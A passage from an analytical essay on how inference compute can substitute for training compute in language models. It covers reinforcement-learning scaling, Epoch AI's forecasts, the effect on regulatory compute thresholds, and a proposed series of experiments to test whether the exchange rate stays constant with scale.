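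GPT-5, in turn, matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on two other benchmarks. Ord says this would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but he inferred that increase from the expected pattern and OpenAI has not confirmed it, so the comparison can't test whether the rate stays constant. A confirmed increase would be evidence that it does, because two successive steps would then have the same rate.

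### Longer reasoning as a product of training

Much of the benefit of RL comes from letting a model reason for longer. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model that was probably its base. At the same answer length, Sonnet 3.7 did only somewhat better. Most of the improvement came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

In *How well does RL scale*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter asked whether a version of xAI's Grok 4 with 10,000 times less RL could match the original's performance if given 100 times more inference. Ord replied that RL also enables a model to benefit from more inference. The rate of 0.5 therefore applies only where both models can benefit from the extra tokens, and more RL may extend the range over which the trade is possible.

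Longer reasoning may also explain part of RL's low return on compute. Ord cites DeepSeek's R1, whose answers grew from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over 8,000 training steps. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If performance also depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, each tenfold increase in compute produces half the gain it would if answer length stayed fixed. Developers could limit this effect by controlling answer length, so a different training method might produce a different gain for the same increase in compute.

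The o1 graph of RL compute doesn't give token counts. If o1's answers also got longer during training, some of the improvement it shows came from extra inference, and the rate for RL alone is below 0.5.

RL also complicates the exchange rate between total training compute and inference compute. Early reasoning models used very little RL compute compared with pre-training, so a tenfold increase in RL hardly changed the total. If pre-training stays fixed and each tenfold increase in RL always replaces half an order of magnitude of inference, the same inference saving requires a larger proportional increase in total training compute as RL's share grows.

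| RL compute as a multiple of pre-training | Increase in total training compute | Exchange rate for total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.09 times (0.04 OOM) | 13.5 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.8 times (0.26 OOM) | 1.9 |
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 times (0.74 OOM) | 0.68 |
| 10 to 100 | 9.2 times (0.96 OOM) | 0.52 |

The rate for total training compute falls by a factor of 26 even though the return to RL stays the same. Ord notes that a chart from Grok 4's launch suggested xAI was already using about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Comparisons between early and later reasoning models could therefore show a large change in the exchange rate caused entirely by the mix of training methods.

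### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded to Ord in February 2026. It agreed that RL gains come largely through longer reasoning, and that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve. But it questioned the estimate of 10,000 because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes of its graphs, the graphs had few points, and outsiders don't know the details that often affect scaling trends.

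Epoch AI also argued that better methods could make RL more productive. It cited a study in which one method improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. If OpenAI doubled its return to RL and the return to inference stayed the same, the exchange rate would rise from 0.5 to 1. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that methods can differ this much. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had little reason to optimise RL at first, when RL was a small part of the total cost, but had probably improved it since.

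Ord's estimate and Epoch AI's objection could both be right, because the estimate describes the methods OpenAI used for o1 and o3, while the objection concerns what later methods might achieve. If better methods raised the rate, that wouldn't be evidence against scale independence, which assumes a fixed recipe.

### How much two orders of magnitude can show

The o1 graphs are stronger evidence for a rate of about 0.5 than for any claim about how that rate changes. If each graph had five evenly spaced points, each with an error of 5 percentage points, the ratio of the slopes would be 0.55, with a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. That would make a one-for-one trade unlikely for o1.

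OpenAI published only one training-compute curve and one inference-compute curve for o1, so the graphs can't show whether the return to inference compute changes with more RL. The later comparison of o1 with o3 adds a second inference curve, but o3 may differ from o1 in more than the amount of RL.

The RL graph covers only two orders of magnitude of compute, so it also shows little about where improvement stops. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% and one with a ceiling of 80% can both pass through 33% and 66% at the ends of the graph, and they differ by only about 2 percentage points in the middle. Reaching 80% accuracy would take another 1.05 orders of magnitude of RL compute if the ceiling is 100%, but no amount would be enough if the ceiling is 80%. The o3 graph reaches 88%, which suggests that the ceiling is above 80%, at least for o3.

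*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes accuracy during RL with an S-curve and finds that different methods level off at different accuracies. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the early part of the curve predicted the final result well. RL results can therefore be predictable when the method is fixed, but a curve from one method may not apply to another.

The return to RL may also depend on model size. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) studied mathematical reasoning in models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off, and at first the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one for the same compute. If the return to inference stayed the same across these sizes, the exchange rate would rise with model size and then level off. *An Empirical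 Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) says that few studies of RL scaling exist, so there is little to compare these results with.

### Missing figures for the newest models

Outsiders can measure the scores and often the token counts of the newest closed models, but they rarely know the training compute. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the training of current flagship models "largely opaque" and notes that developers have not confirmed even the common estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP for models like GPT-4.

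Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute when it has enough information. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model it estimated at above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also projects how many models will pass a given level of compute, but it bases these projections only on models it can estimate, so they don't provide the missing figures for individual models. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, September 2026) describes a newer tool that estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference. These estimates cover whole companies, so they don't show how much compute went into any one model.

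People also estimate a model's size from the hardware that probably runs it. In *My picture of the present in AI*, an online discussion, one participant guesses from the memory of Google's chips that Anthropic's Mythos might have 10 trillion parameters. To estimate compute, we would also need to know how many of those parameters the model uses for each token. The discussion mentions shares from about one in eight, for GPT-4, to one in 30, for the open model Kimi K2. At those shares, a model with 10 trillion parameters would use 1.25 trillion or 330 billion per token, a difference of 0.57 OOM in inference compute. Even if we knew the number of training tokens, the estimate of training compute would differ by the same amount.

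Errors of this size can easily look like a change in the exchange rate. Suppose three models were trained with 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in training compute replaces 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) of inference compute, so the true rate is 1.2 throughout. If outsiders underestimate the largest model's training compute by a factor of three, the last step looks like 0.52 OOM instead of 1, and the rate appears to rise from 1.2 to 2.3.

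## What forecasts and compute thresholds take from the exchange rate

Nobody outside the companies that build the newest models can measure the exchange rate for those models, but forecasters and regulators still need one. They mostly take a rate from older work and assume it still holds. Some of their conclusions would be almost the same if the rate changed, while others depend on trading training compute for inference compute over several orders of magnitude.

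### Dividing a budget between training and inference

In early 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Language models at the time were trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and training takes three times as much compute per token as inference, so a training run and a year of use took similar amounts of compute. That fits Epoch AI's argument that a company should divide its compute about equally between training and inference.

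A given level of performance takes the least total compute when *T* = *rI*, where *T* is training compute, *I* is inference compute for all users and *r* is the exchange rate. Training should therefore get *r*/(1 + *r*) of the total. If β orders of magnitude of training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute, *r* is α/β and training's share is α/(α + β). For example, if *r* is 2, a company with 300 zettaFLOP (3 × 10²³ FLOP) should use 200 for training and 100 for inference. If it used 150 for each, it would get performance that a 2:1 split could reach with about 283 in total.

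The best share of compute to use for training changes slowly as the exchange rate changes. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, forecasts that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. Suppose the rate starts at 1.4 and rises or falls by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in training compute. The best share for training would go from 58% to 68% if the rate rose, or to 39% if it fell. A company that stayed at 58% would use only 2% more compute than necessary if the rate rose and 8% more if it fell. The best amounts of training and inference compute would differ by more than a factor of ten only if the rate were below 0.1 or above 10.

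Epoch AI thinks its conclusion is most likely to fail because companies can no longer save inference compute by training more. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for training and 100 for inference, the exchange rate is 1, and demand grows tenfold. If the trade is still available, the company should increase training to 316 units, which reduces inference from 1,000 units to 316. If more training no longer saves any inference, the company has to use 100 units for training and 1,000 for inference, so training's share of compute falls to 9%. Each tenfold increase in demand uses up half an order of magnitude of the trade's span if the required performance stays the same.

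*AI in 2030* puts the growth of training compute at four to five times a year and forecasts that growing inference won't slow it. The forecast relies partly on the allocation rule, and Epoch AI again names exhausted trade-offs as the main reason it might fail. A moderate change in the exchange rate would weaken the forecast only slightly.

Company accounts leave the exchange rate uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference. If that split were optimal, the rate would be 1.5. The same calculation gives 3.7 for the Chinese company MiniMax and about 20 for its rival Z.ai. These figures are too high to use directly because, as Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows, most research compute goes to something other than the final run. Developers also have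 to guess future demand, and a young company may train models for customers it doesn't have yet. *AI in 2030* uses other reports of spending and energy to put inference at 60% to 80% of compute, which would imply a rate between 0.25 and 0.67.

### Increasing returns from training once

A company can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI argues that this gives AI increasing returns to scale, meaning that twice the compute produces more than twice the output. The size of the effect depends on the exchange rate.

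With training fixed, twice as many copies do twice as much work, so output is *g*(*T*) × *I* for some function *g*. If one OOM of training always replaces *c* OOM of inference, *g*(*T*) has to be proportional to *T*^*c*, and

output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*.

Doubling both kinds of compute then multiplies output by 2^(1+*c*). The multiplier is 2.8 if *c* is 0.5, 4 if *c* is 1 (roughly the value Epoch AI uses), and 5.3 if *c* is 1.4. Without any trade, *c* is zero and output only doubles.

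Epoch AI applies this to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the chips are used to train and run AI. Each time the stock of chips doubles, training compute doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^*c*, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI presents this as a toy model, and it leaves out a good deal, including wear on the chips.

According to the argument, the trade only has to work while the ratio of training compute to total inference compute stays within fixed limits, because a growing company can increase both together. This addresses the problem that the argument seems to need an unlimited span, while Epoch AI says that even combined techniques typically cover only a few orders of magnitude.

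That restriction helps less than it seems to, because total inference grows only as the company does more work, while the inference compute needed for each piece of work falls in proportion to *T*^(−*c*). If the work stays the same, the company moves along a single equal-performance curve and stops at the end of the span. Epoch AI accepts that there must be an end, since producing a token takes at least about one FLOP, and concludes that increasing returns last for "some number of doublings".

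A span of three OOM of training compute allows ten doublings. If training compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, the middle of the range in *AI in 2030*, a company would use up that span in 4.6 years. A span of one OOM would last about a year and a half. Once the span is used up, output would grow only in proportion to inference compute, and growth in the chip economy would slow to an ordinary exponential.

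Companies could then move on to harder work, which has its own equal-performance curve. Scale independence would make the new curve as long as the old one. But to tell whether total output was still accelerating, we'd need to know how much the harder work is worth compared with the easier work, and the formula gives all output the same value.

A drifting exchange rate affects the size of increasing returns more than whether they exist. If *c* is 1 for the first tenfold increase in both kinds of compute and 0.5 for the next, output rises 100-fold and then 32-fold, both more than the tenfold increase in compute.

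### Whether small developers catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* concludes that the gap in loss between the leading AI companies and a developer with a fixed budget eventually closes, and this conclusion depends much less on the exchange rate. The companies' spending on training grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while the developer always spends $1,000. Better hardware and algorithms multiply the effective compute of both by about 3.9 each year. Loss falls towards a floor as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.155. With those figures, the gap widens for about 3.3 years after the two start level, and then closes.

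To extend this to inference, the paper assumes a one-for-one exchange, taken from Villalobos and Atkinson. To see how much this matters, we can let the leading companies also multiply their inference compute by 3.6 each year, with everything else the same. At an exchange rate of 1, the gap peaks after 2.7 years and is about 55% larger at its peak. At a rate of 2, it peaks after 3.0 years and is about 30% larger.

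The gap eventually closes whatever the exchange rate, because it can't exceed the distance between the small developer's loss and the floor, and that distance shrinks every year as hardware and algorithms improve. The exchange rate affects the size of the lead and, to a small extent, when it peaks.

It is much less certain that a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability. The paper notes that a tiny improvement in average loss can come from learning arithmetic, and that a slight advantage may be enough to win a contest. It adds that reinforcement learning and synthetic data could change what AI models learn, which would put them outside the scope of the paper's own model. The paper advises governments that limits on total compute may not keep advanced abilities from spreading. That advice depends on loss being a good guide to ability and on cheap compute continuing to improve.

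### Ord's argument about training-compute thresholds

Laws that target powerful AI models often identify them by training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked.

Ord argued in February 2025 that inference scaling threatens to break this approach. By his rule of thumb, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times more inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 10²⁷ in his example. Its training compute would still be below every threshold mentioned above.

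Someone with only a few important tasks could use even more inference on each one, such as 100,000 times more in Ord's example. Ord also says that many inference methods reach a plateau where more compute doesn't help, although companies were quickly finding methods that raise it.

Ord (2025) makes the case more cautiously in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, an October 2025 technical report for the research institute GovAI. He says that inference scaling "complicates" the use of thresholds but that regulators needn't abandon them. The most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training compute, because they benefit from extra inference too. He keeps the example of the 10²⁴ model but says that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude of extra inference.

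It also suggests that regulators could test models with large inference budgets instead of judging them by their immediate answers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires developers to take inference compute into account. A law could also set a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to make use of long reasoning, or rely more on tests of what models can do, which the AI Act allows and SB 53 doesn't.

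Ruiloba Portilla replied to Ord's original essay in August 2026. He examined a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²². In his data, more training raised scores at any inference budget, while extra inference eventually stopped helping. He therefore concluded that thresholds remain useful and that Ord's example is somewhat less worrying than it seemed.

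Ruiloba Portilla and Ord disagree very little about the exchange rate. At Ruiloba Portilla's published figure of 1.4, replacing three orders of magnitude of training compute would take 4.2 orders of inference compute, while Ord's example has four. They disagree about whether a model can use that much inference, which is a question about the span. Ruiloba Portilla's evidence on this is mixed, because the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally rose over time. He writes that it "remains unclear" how training compute affects the point at which more tokens stop helping.

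His finding that more training helps at any inference budget is a good reason to think that the most capable system will be above the threshold. But if the concern is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, a smaller model with much more inference might be good enough, even though a larger model would do better with the same inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed counting inference towards the threshold to close the gap. They suggest that 2 to 3 orders of magnitude of inference above the usual amount should generally count as about 2 orders of magnitude of training, and that for mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 should count as 3 to 4. Epoch AI gave much the same figures in 2023 for models like GPT-4. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind such estimates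 weren't designed to measure them.

Their proposal would write an exchange rate into law. It would also make a model's legal status depend on how people use it. Ord sees this as a serious problem because the thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, not dangerous uses. A developer who releases a model's parameters can't know how much inference its users will run.

### Replacing two orders of magnitude of training

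*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) says that an ability that normally requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training may need only 10²⁴ with enough inference, but it doesn't specify how much inference is enough. The table gives the amount under three assumptions, all starting from an exchange rate of 1.4.

| Assumption | Extra inference compute | Extra tokens | Answers before total compute is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
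| Rate stays at 1.4 | 2.8 OOM (630 times) | 6,300 times | 86 million |
| Rate is 1.4 for the first OOM and 1.9 for the second | 3.3 OOM (2,000 times) | 20,000 times | 27 million |
| Rate is 1.4 but the span is 1 OOM | Impossible | Impossible | None |

The last two columns assume both models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the smaller one uses a tenth as much compute per token. They also assume the larger model's answers are 1,000 tokens long. The smaller model saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, and the last column shows how many answers it can give before the extra inference uses up that saving.

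Both possible trades are unfavorable for a company with hundreds of millions of users, and the second is about three times worse than the first. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants a thousand answers, because even at the higher rate those answers take 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the training compute saved. Whether a threshold would stop a determined person with a narrow aim therefore depends little on the rate and much more on the span. Villalobos and Atkinson found a span of one OOM for sampling when answers are hard to check, as they would be for many dangerous tasks.

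Under all three assumptions, 25 times more inference lets the 10²⁴ model match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold that ignores inference therefore can't separate models by ability when their training compute differs by a factor of ten or less. More training still improves performance at a given inference budget, so training compute remains a reasonable way to find the models most worth testing. The case for some increasing returns over the first order of magnitude also holds, as does the case for roughly equal spending if companies are still within the span.

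Ord's full example, in which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷, is much more sensitive to assumptions about the trade. At a constant exchange rate, the smaller model would need about 16,000 times more inference compute. If the rate kept rising by 0.5 with each order of magnitude, it would need 500,000 times more. If the trade spanned only one order of magnitude, the smaller model could not match the larger one.

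The rule that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would count a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 1,000 times more inference compute as a 10²⁶ FLOP model. At a constant rate of 1.4, that figure is slightly too low. With the rising rate, the model would be equivalent to one trained with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the rule would still be fairly close. But if the span is one OOM, the model is equivalent to one trained with only 10²⁵ FLOP, and the rule would overstate its equivalent training compute by a factor of ten.

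## What evidence would establish scale independence

Whether a small model can stand in for a much larger one depends on the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute, and on the span over which it can do so. Nobody has measured either over a wide enough range of compute. Researchers could measure both by training a series of language models for this purpose, which would take fewer GPU-hours than OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-120b alone.

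### One recipe at many sizes

Suppose a team trains models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴ FLOP in steps of half an order of magnitude. At 20 tokens per parameter, that gives 13 models with about 91 million to 91 billion parameters. They all need the same data, design and training algorithm. If the larger models also had better data, the return to training would look higher than it is, and the exchange rate would seem to change with scale.

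The best settings change with model size, so the recipe needs a rule for adjusting them, which the team fixes before the large runs. In Marin's Delphi family, for example, the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.3, so training on ten times as many tokens halves it. The extra tuning that small models need is practical because, as Lourie and colleagues calculate, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters.

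Lourie and colleagues also expect a few well-separated model sizes to be more informative than many close together. That is true for estimating a slope, but intermediate sizes help to show whether the slope changes gradually or abruptly, and they add little to the total compute.

### Filling the grid

Each model then answers the same questions with different amounts of inference compute, such as 1 to 10,000 samples. The team has to vary inference compute for the larger models too. Suppose it tested every model with one sample and only the smallest model with more. If we measure *t* and *i* (the logarithms of training and inference compute) from the smallest model with one sample, then either *t* or *i* is zero at every data point. The interaction term *b*₁₂*ti* is therefore always zero, so the team can't estimate *b*₁₂ from these data. Snell and colleagues didn't give larger models extra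 inference compute.

The extra tests take little compute compared with training. Drawing 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens to each of 1,000 questions takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP with the largest model and 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP with all 13 models. The total for all 13 is 0.4% of the compute for the largest training run. The team can use the same answers to calculate pass@k for every smaller number of samples.

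With a full grid, the team can take one model's performance with a single answer and find how much inference compute models with a tenth and a hundredth of its training compute need to match it. This gives the rate for the first tenfold cut in training compute at 11 scales and for the second at nine. Comparing first cuts only with first cuts, and second only with second, prevents a bend in the equal-performance curve from being mistaken for a change with scale.

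### Linked sets of questions

No single test works for the whole series of Delphi models. Marin says that the models' accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. Six of the 13 models would be below that level. On easy tests, the large models score near the maximum. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.4 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and the middle model answers a question correctly half the time, the smallest model answers it correctly 1.5% of the time and the largest 98.5% of the time.

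The team therefore needs several sets of questions, from very easy to very hard, and a way to put the results on one scale. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, does this by estimating an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty *z* for each question. The probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*(θ − *z*))),

where *d* measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. Only the difference θ − *z* matters. If small models took only the easy set and large models only the hard one, we could add any constant to the abilities of the large models and the difficulties of their questions without changing a single prediction. Some models have to take both sets to fix that constant.

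Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, applied the method to 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and after the questions were calibrated, 50 per benchmark were enough for reliable estimates. They also extended the method to repeated sampling, with 12 models and 120 questions, though they call this evidence preliminary. Ability estimates carry over only between benchmarks that measure the same thing, so the question sets should cover one skill at increasing difficulty, such as mathematics from simple sums to competition problems.

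A test of scale independence should not assume that θ rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. When success on a question is rare, *p* is close to *e*^(*d*(θ − *z*)), so that assumption makes *p* a fixed power of training compute and makes the exchange rate for sampling on that question constant. A safer approach is to treat every combination of model and inference budget as a separate test-taker, as Patel and colleagues did with reasoning levels, and then look at how θ varies with compute.

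Overlapping sets also help to separate the effects of difficulty and scale. Comparing the results of one pair of models on two sets shows how the rate depends on difficulty, and comparing two pairs of models on the same set shows how it depends on scale.

### Counting inference for long answers

The 2*N* approximation leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which matters for long answers, and it ignores the time chips spend reading memory. For each new token, the chip has to read stored data about every earlier one, called the key-value cache, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, convert the reading into equivalent FLOP, using the number of operations the chip could have done in the same time. Leaving out the prompt, an answer of *L* tokens then takes about

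2*NL* + *aSL*²,

where *S* is the size of the cache per token and *a* depends on the chip and the design of the attention mechanism. The second term grows with the square of the length. Beyond about 4,000 tokens, they estimate that it is 10 to 1,000 times the first.

The key-value cache grows much more slowly than the model. In the Qwen3 family, 32,000 tokens take up 3.5 GB in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 8 GB in the 32-billion-parameter one. Small models therefore save much less on long answers than their size suggests. By parameter count alone, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter model. When attention and memory dominate, those 8,000 tokens are equivalent to only 9,000 from the smaller model.

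This can change the exchange rate a lot. Suppose a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters and needs five times as many tokens to match the larger model. In Qwen3, doubling the parameters multiplies the cache size by 1.18, so the smaller model's cache would be about three quarters the size of the larger one's.

| Main component of inference compute | Use of the extra tokens | Inference compared with the larger model | Exchange rate |
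|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Either | 1.6 times | 0.2 |
| Attention and memory | Five answers of the same length | 3.8 times | 0.6 |
| Attention and memory | One answer five times as long | 19 times | 1.3 |

The test has to cover the same range of answer lengths at every model size. Otherwise, if answers got longer as models grew, the rate could appear to rise from 0.2 to 1.3 even though the smaller model always needed five times as many tokens. Estimating compute from parameter counts alone would miss a real change in the compute needed.

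Sadhukhan and colleagues found that the method of counting compute also changes which model is best. On a set of AIME problems, a 14-billion-parameter model was more efficient than models with 4 or 8 billion, even at accuracies below 40%. Under the older method, every size was the best choice for some budget. Small models became competitive again with sparse attention, which reads only part of the cache. The best measure for the main result is probably FLOP including attention, because it doesn't depend on the chip and uses the same unit as training compute. The team should report hardware cost separately, and both figures should include any model that checks the answers.

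### How constant is constant enough?

Imprecise experiments usually find no significant change in the exchange rate, so showing that the rate is constant requires a stricter check, an equivalence test. Before the experiment, researchers choose a margin, which is the largest change that wouldn't matter. They call the rate constant only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies within that margin.

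The right margin depends on how people will use the rate. Suppose a forecaster can accept an error of a factor of two, or 0.3 OOM, in the inference compute needed to replace one OOM of training. The ends of the series are three OOM from its centre, so the margin is a change in the rate of 0.1 per OOM of training compute. Extending the result to 10²⁷ FLOP would require a margin of 0.05.

The fitted formula must let the rate change, with an interaction term and separate terms for flattening scores. The team also needs more than one model for most of the sizes. In the earlier example, each result has noise of 0.3, and the gain from inference varies between models by 0.1 per OOM. With 13 models and nine levels of inference over four OOM, the change in the rate has a standard error of 0.046. Even if the true rate were constant, the 95% range would fit inside the 0.1 margin only 17% of the time.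 Training three models at every size up to 10²³ FLOP would reduce the standard error to 0.031 and raise that chance to 80%.

### A forecast at a larger scale

The team should also fit its formulas to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP and publish a forecast before it tests larger ones. Roberts and colleagues held out overtrained models instead of larger ones, so their test didn't show whether their formulas hold for larger models. The team should predict how much inference compute a model trained with 10²³ FLOP needs to match one answer from a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecast of loss alone could be accurate even if the trade between training and inference compute changed.

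Forecasts of loss have been accurate over this distance, including outside language modeling. *Predict before you train* (2026), a paper on models for particle physics, fitted a law to runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The law predicted the loss of five further models, trained with up to 113 times more compute, to within 1%.

Predicting a size left out from the middle of the range is a much easier test than predicting sizes beyond it. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 Delphi runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to predict losses both within that range and for seven larger runs. When its best method predicted a compute level left out of the 81 runs, the average error was 0.0044 nats (the unit of loss). At 10²³ FLOP, the error was 0.032, about seven times larger. The choice of formula also mattered more for the larger runs. A Chinchilla fit had an average error of 0.149 nats on the seven, compared with 0.018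 for the Delphi team's own forecast.

The usual error ranges are often too narrow when results from smaller models are used to forecast larger ones. In a simulation based on the Pythia models, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that ordinary 95% ranges covered the results at larger, held-out scales only 61% of the time. The team should therefore check its ranges by forecasting some of the smaller models from others before relying on them for the largest.

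### What the series would cost

Each model uses about 3.2 times as much training compute as the one below it, so training every model once takes 1 + 0.32 + 0.1 + 0.03 + … ≈ 1.46 times the compute of the largest run, which uses 10²⁴ FLOP. As multiples of that run, training two more copies of every model up to 10²³ FLOP adds 0.29, tuning the five smallest sizes with 256 runs each adds 0.04, and sampling adds about 0.01. The total is about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

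If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40% of its peak speed, this takes 1.25 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per hour, the compute would cost $2.5 million, not counting staff or failed runs. That is less than 0.1% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025. A government institute could also pay for it, as could a large nonprofit such as the Allen Institute for AI, which has already trained an OLMo-2 model with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Extending the series to 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $250 million, which probably only governments and the largest companies could afford.

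Researchers could run a partial test now on the Delphi models, which anyone can download. These models were trained with one recipe on 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, with three runs each at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Drawing 10,000 answers of 300 tokens to each of 1,000 questions from the largest model would take 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.15% of its training compute. Researchers could then compare the rate at which training compute trades for inference compute between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP of training with the rate between 10²² and 10²³. With only one run at 10²³ FLOP, they could detect a large change in the rate but couldn't rule out a moderate one.

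The Delphi models handle at most 4,096 tokens at a time and have had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so they can't test long reasoning. They also aren't overtrained, but researchers could study overtraining with *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), which trained four model sizes on four amounts of data each. These 16 runs were meant to predict the performance of two larger models, which have 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained on about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter. The runs took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1% of the larger models' compute. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) released models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, which could provide more data on small training runs. It found that scaling helps some subjects more than others, so a constant rate of trade between training and inference compute in one subject wouldn't establish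 a constant rate in the rest.

### Would a clean experiment describe real models?

The most serious objection is that a controlled series could find a constant rate that doesn't apply to any model people use, because developers change the data, the design and the amount of reinforcement learning as they scale up. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 58 trillion training tokens, so a developer might turn to repeated or synthetic text. Zhao lists shortages of good data among the reasons why scaling laws fail beyond the range they were fitted to, and argues that returns to inference are better described by a separate exponent for each task, checking method and inference method.

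The alternative is to measure released models repeatedly. Each time a developer releases several sizes together, a testing organisation could run them on the linked question sets and count inference compute in the same way. Developers would have to disclose training compute, at least confidentially. After several generations, the results would show whether the rate had stayed stable while companies changed their methods. This matters more to forecasters than whether the rate stays constant under a fixed recipe. It also matters more to regulators, because their rules apply to models as companies build them.

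Observing released models alone can't show why a rate is stable. Greater scale might lower it by 0.1 with each generation while better training methods raise it by the same amount, so the rate would look constant until the methods stopped improving. Training a series of models of different sizes with the same methods would isolate the effect of scale. It could also show whether a change in the rate across released models came from their size or their training methods.

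The team could also bring the two approaches closer together. Repeating the series up to 10²² FLOP with a different recipe would add compute equal to only about 1.5% of the largest run's. The team could also give every model the same kind of reinforcement learning, with RL compute as a fixed share of pre-training compute. If the rate stayed constant under several quite different recipes, it would be more reasonable to expect it to stay constant under the next one.

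### Results that would count against it

If the models up to 10²² FLOP show a constant rate of 1.4, the 10²³ model should need 25 times as much inference compute to match a single answer from the 10²⁴ model. With a margin of a factor of two either way, any result between 13 and 50 times would agree with the forecast. If the model needed 100 times as much, the rate for that step would be 2.0, which would be strong evidence against scale independence for this recipe, task and method if repeated runs ruled out chance.

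A gradual change would also refute scale independence if the whole 95% range lay beyond 0.1 per order of magnitude. If the range included values inside and outside that margin, the question would remain open. Scale independence would also be false if the trade had a shorter span for large models than for small ones, even at the same rate.

A difference between tasks in the rate at which inference compute replaces training compute wouldn't count against scale independence, and neither would a shift close to a perfect score. If the rate changes as models grow, but every model was tested with the same weak checker, researchers should repeat the test with a checker that makes no mistakes, such as a program that verifies formal proofs. If the change disappears, the weak checker caused it.
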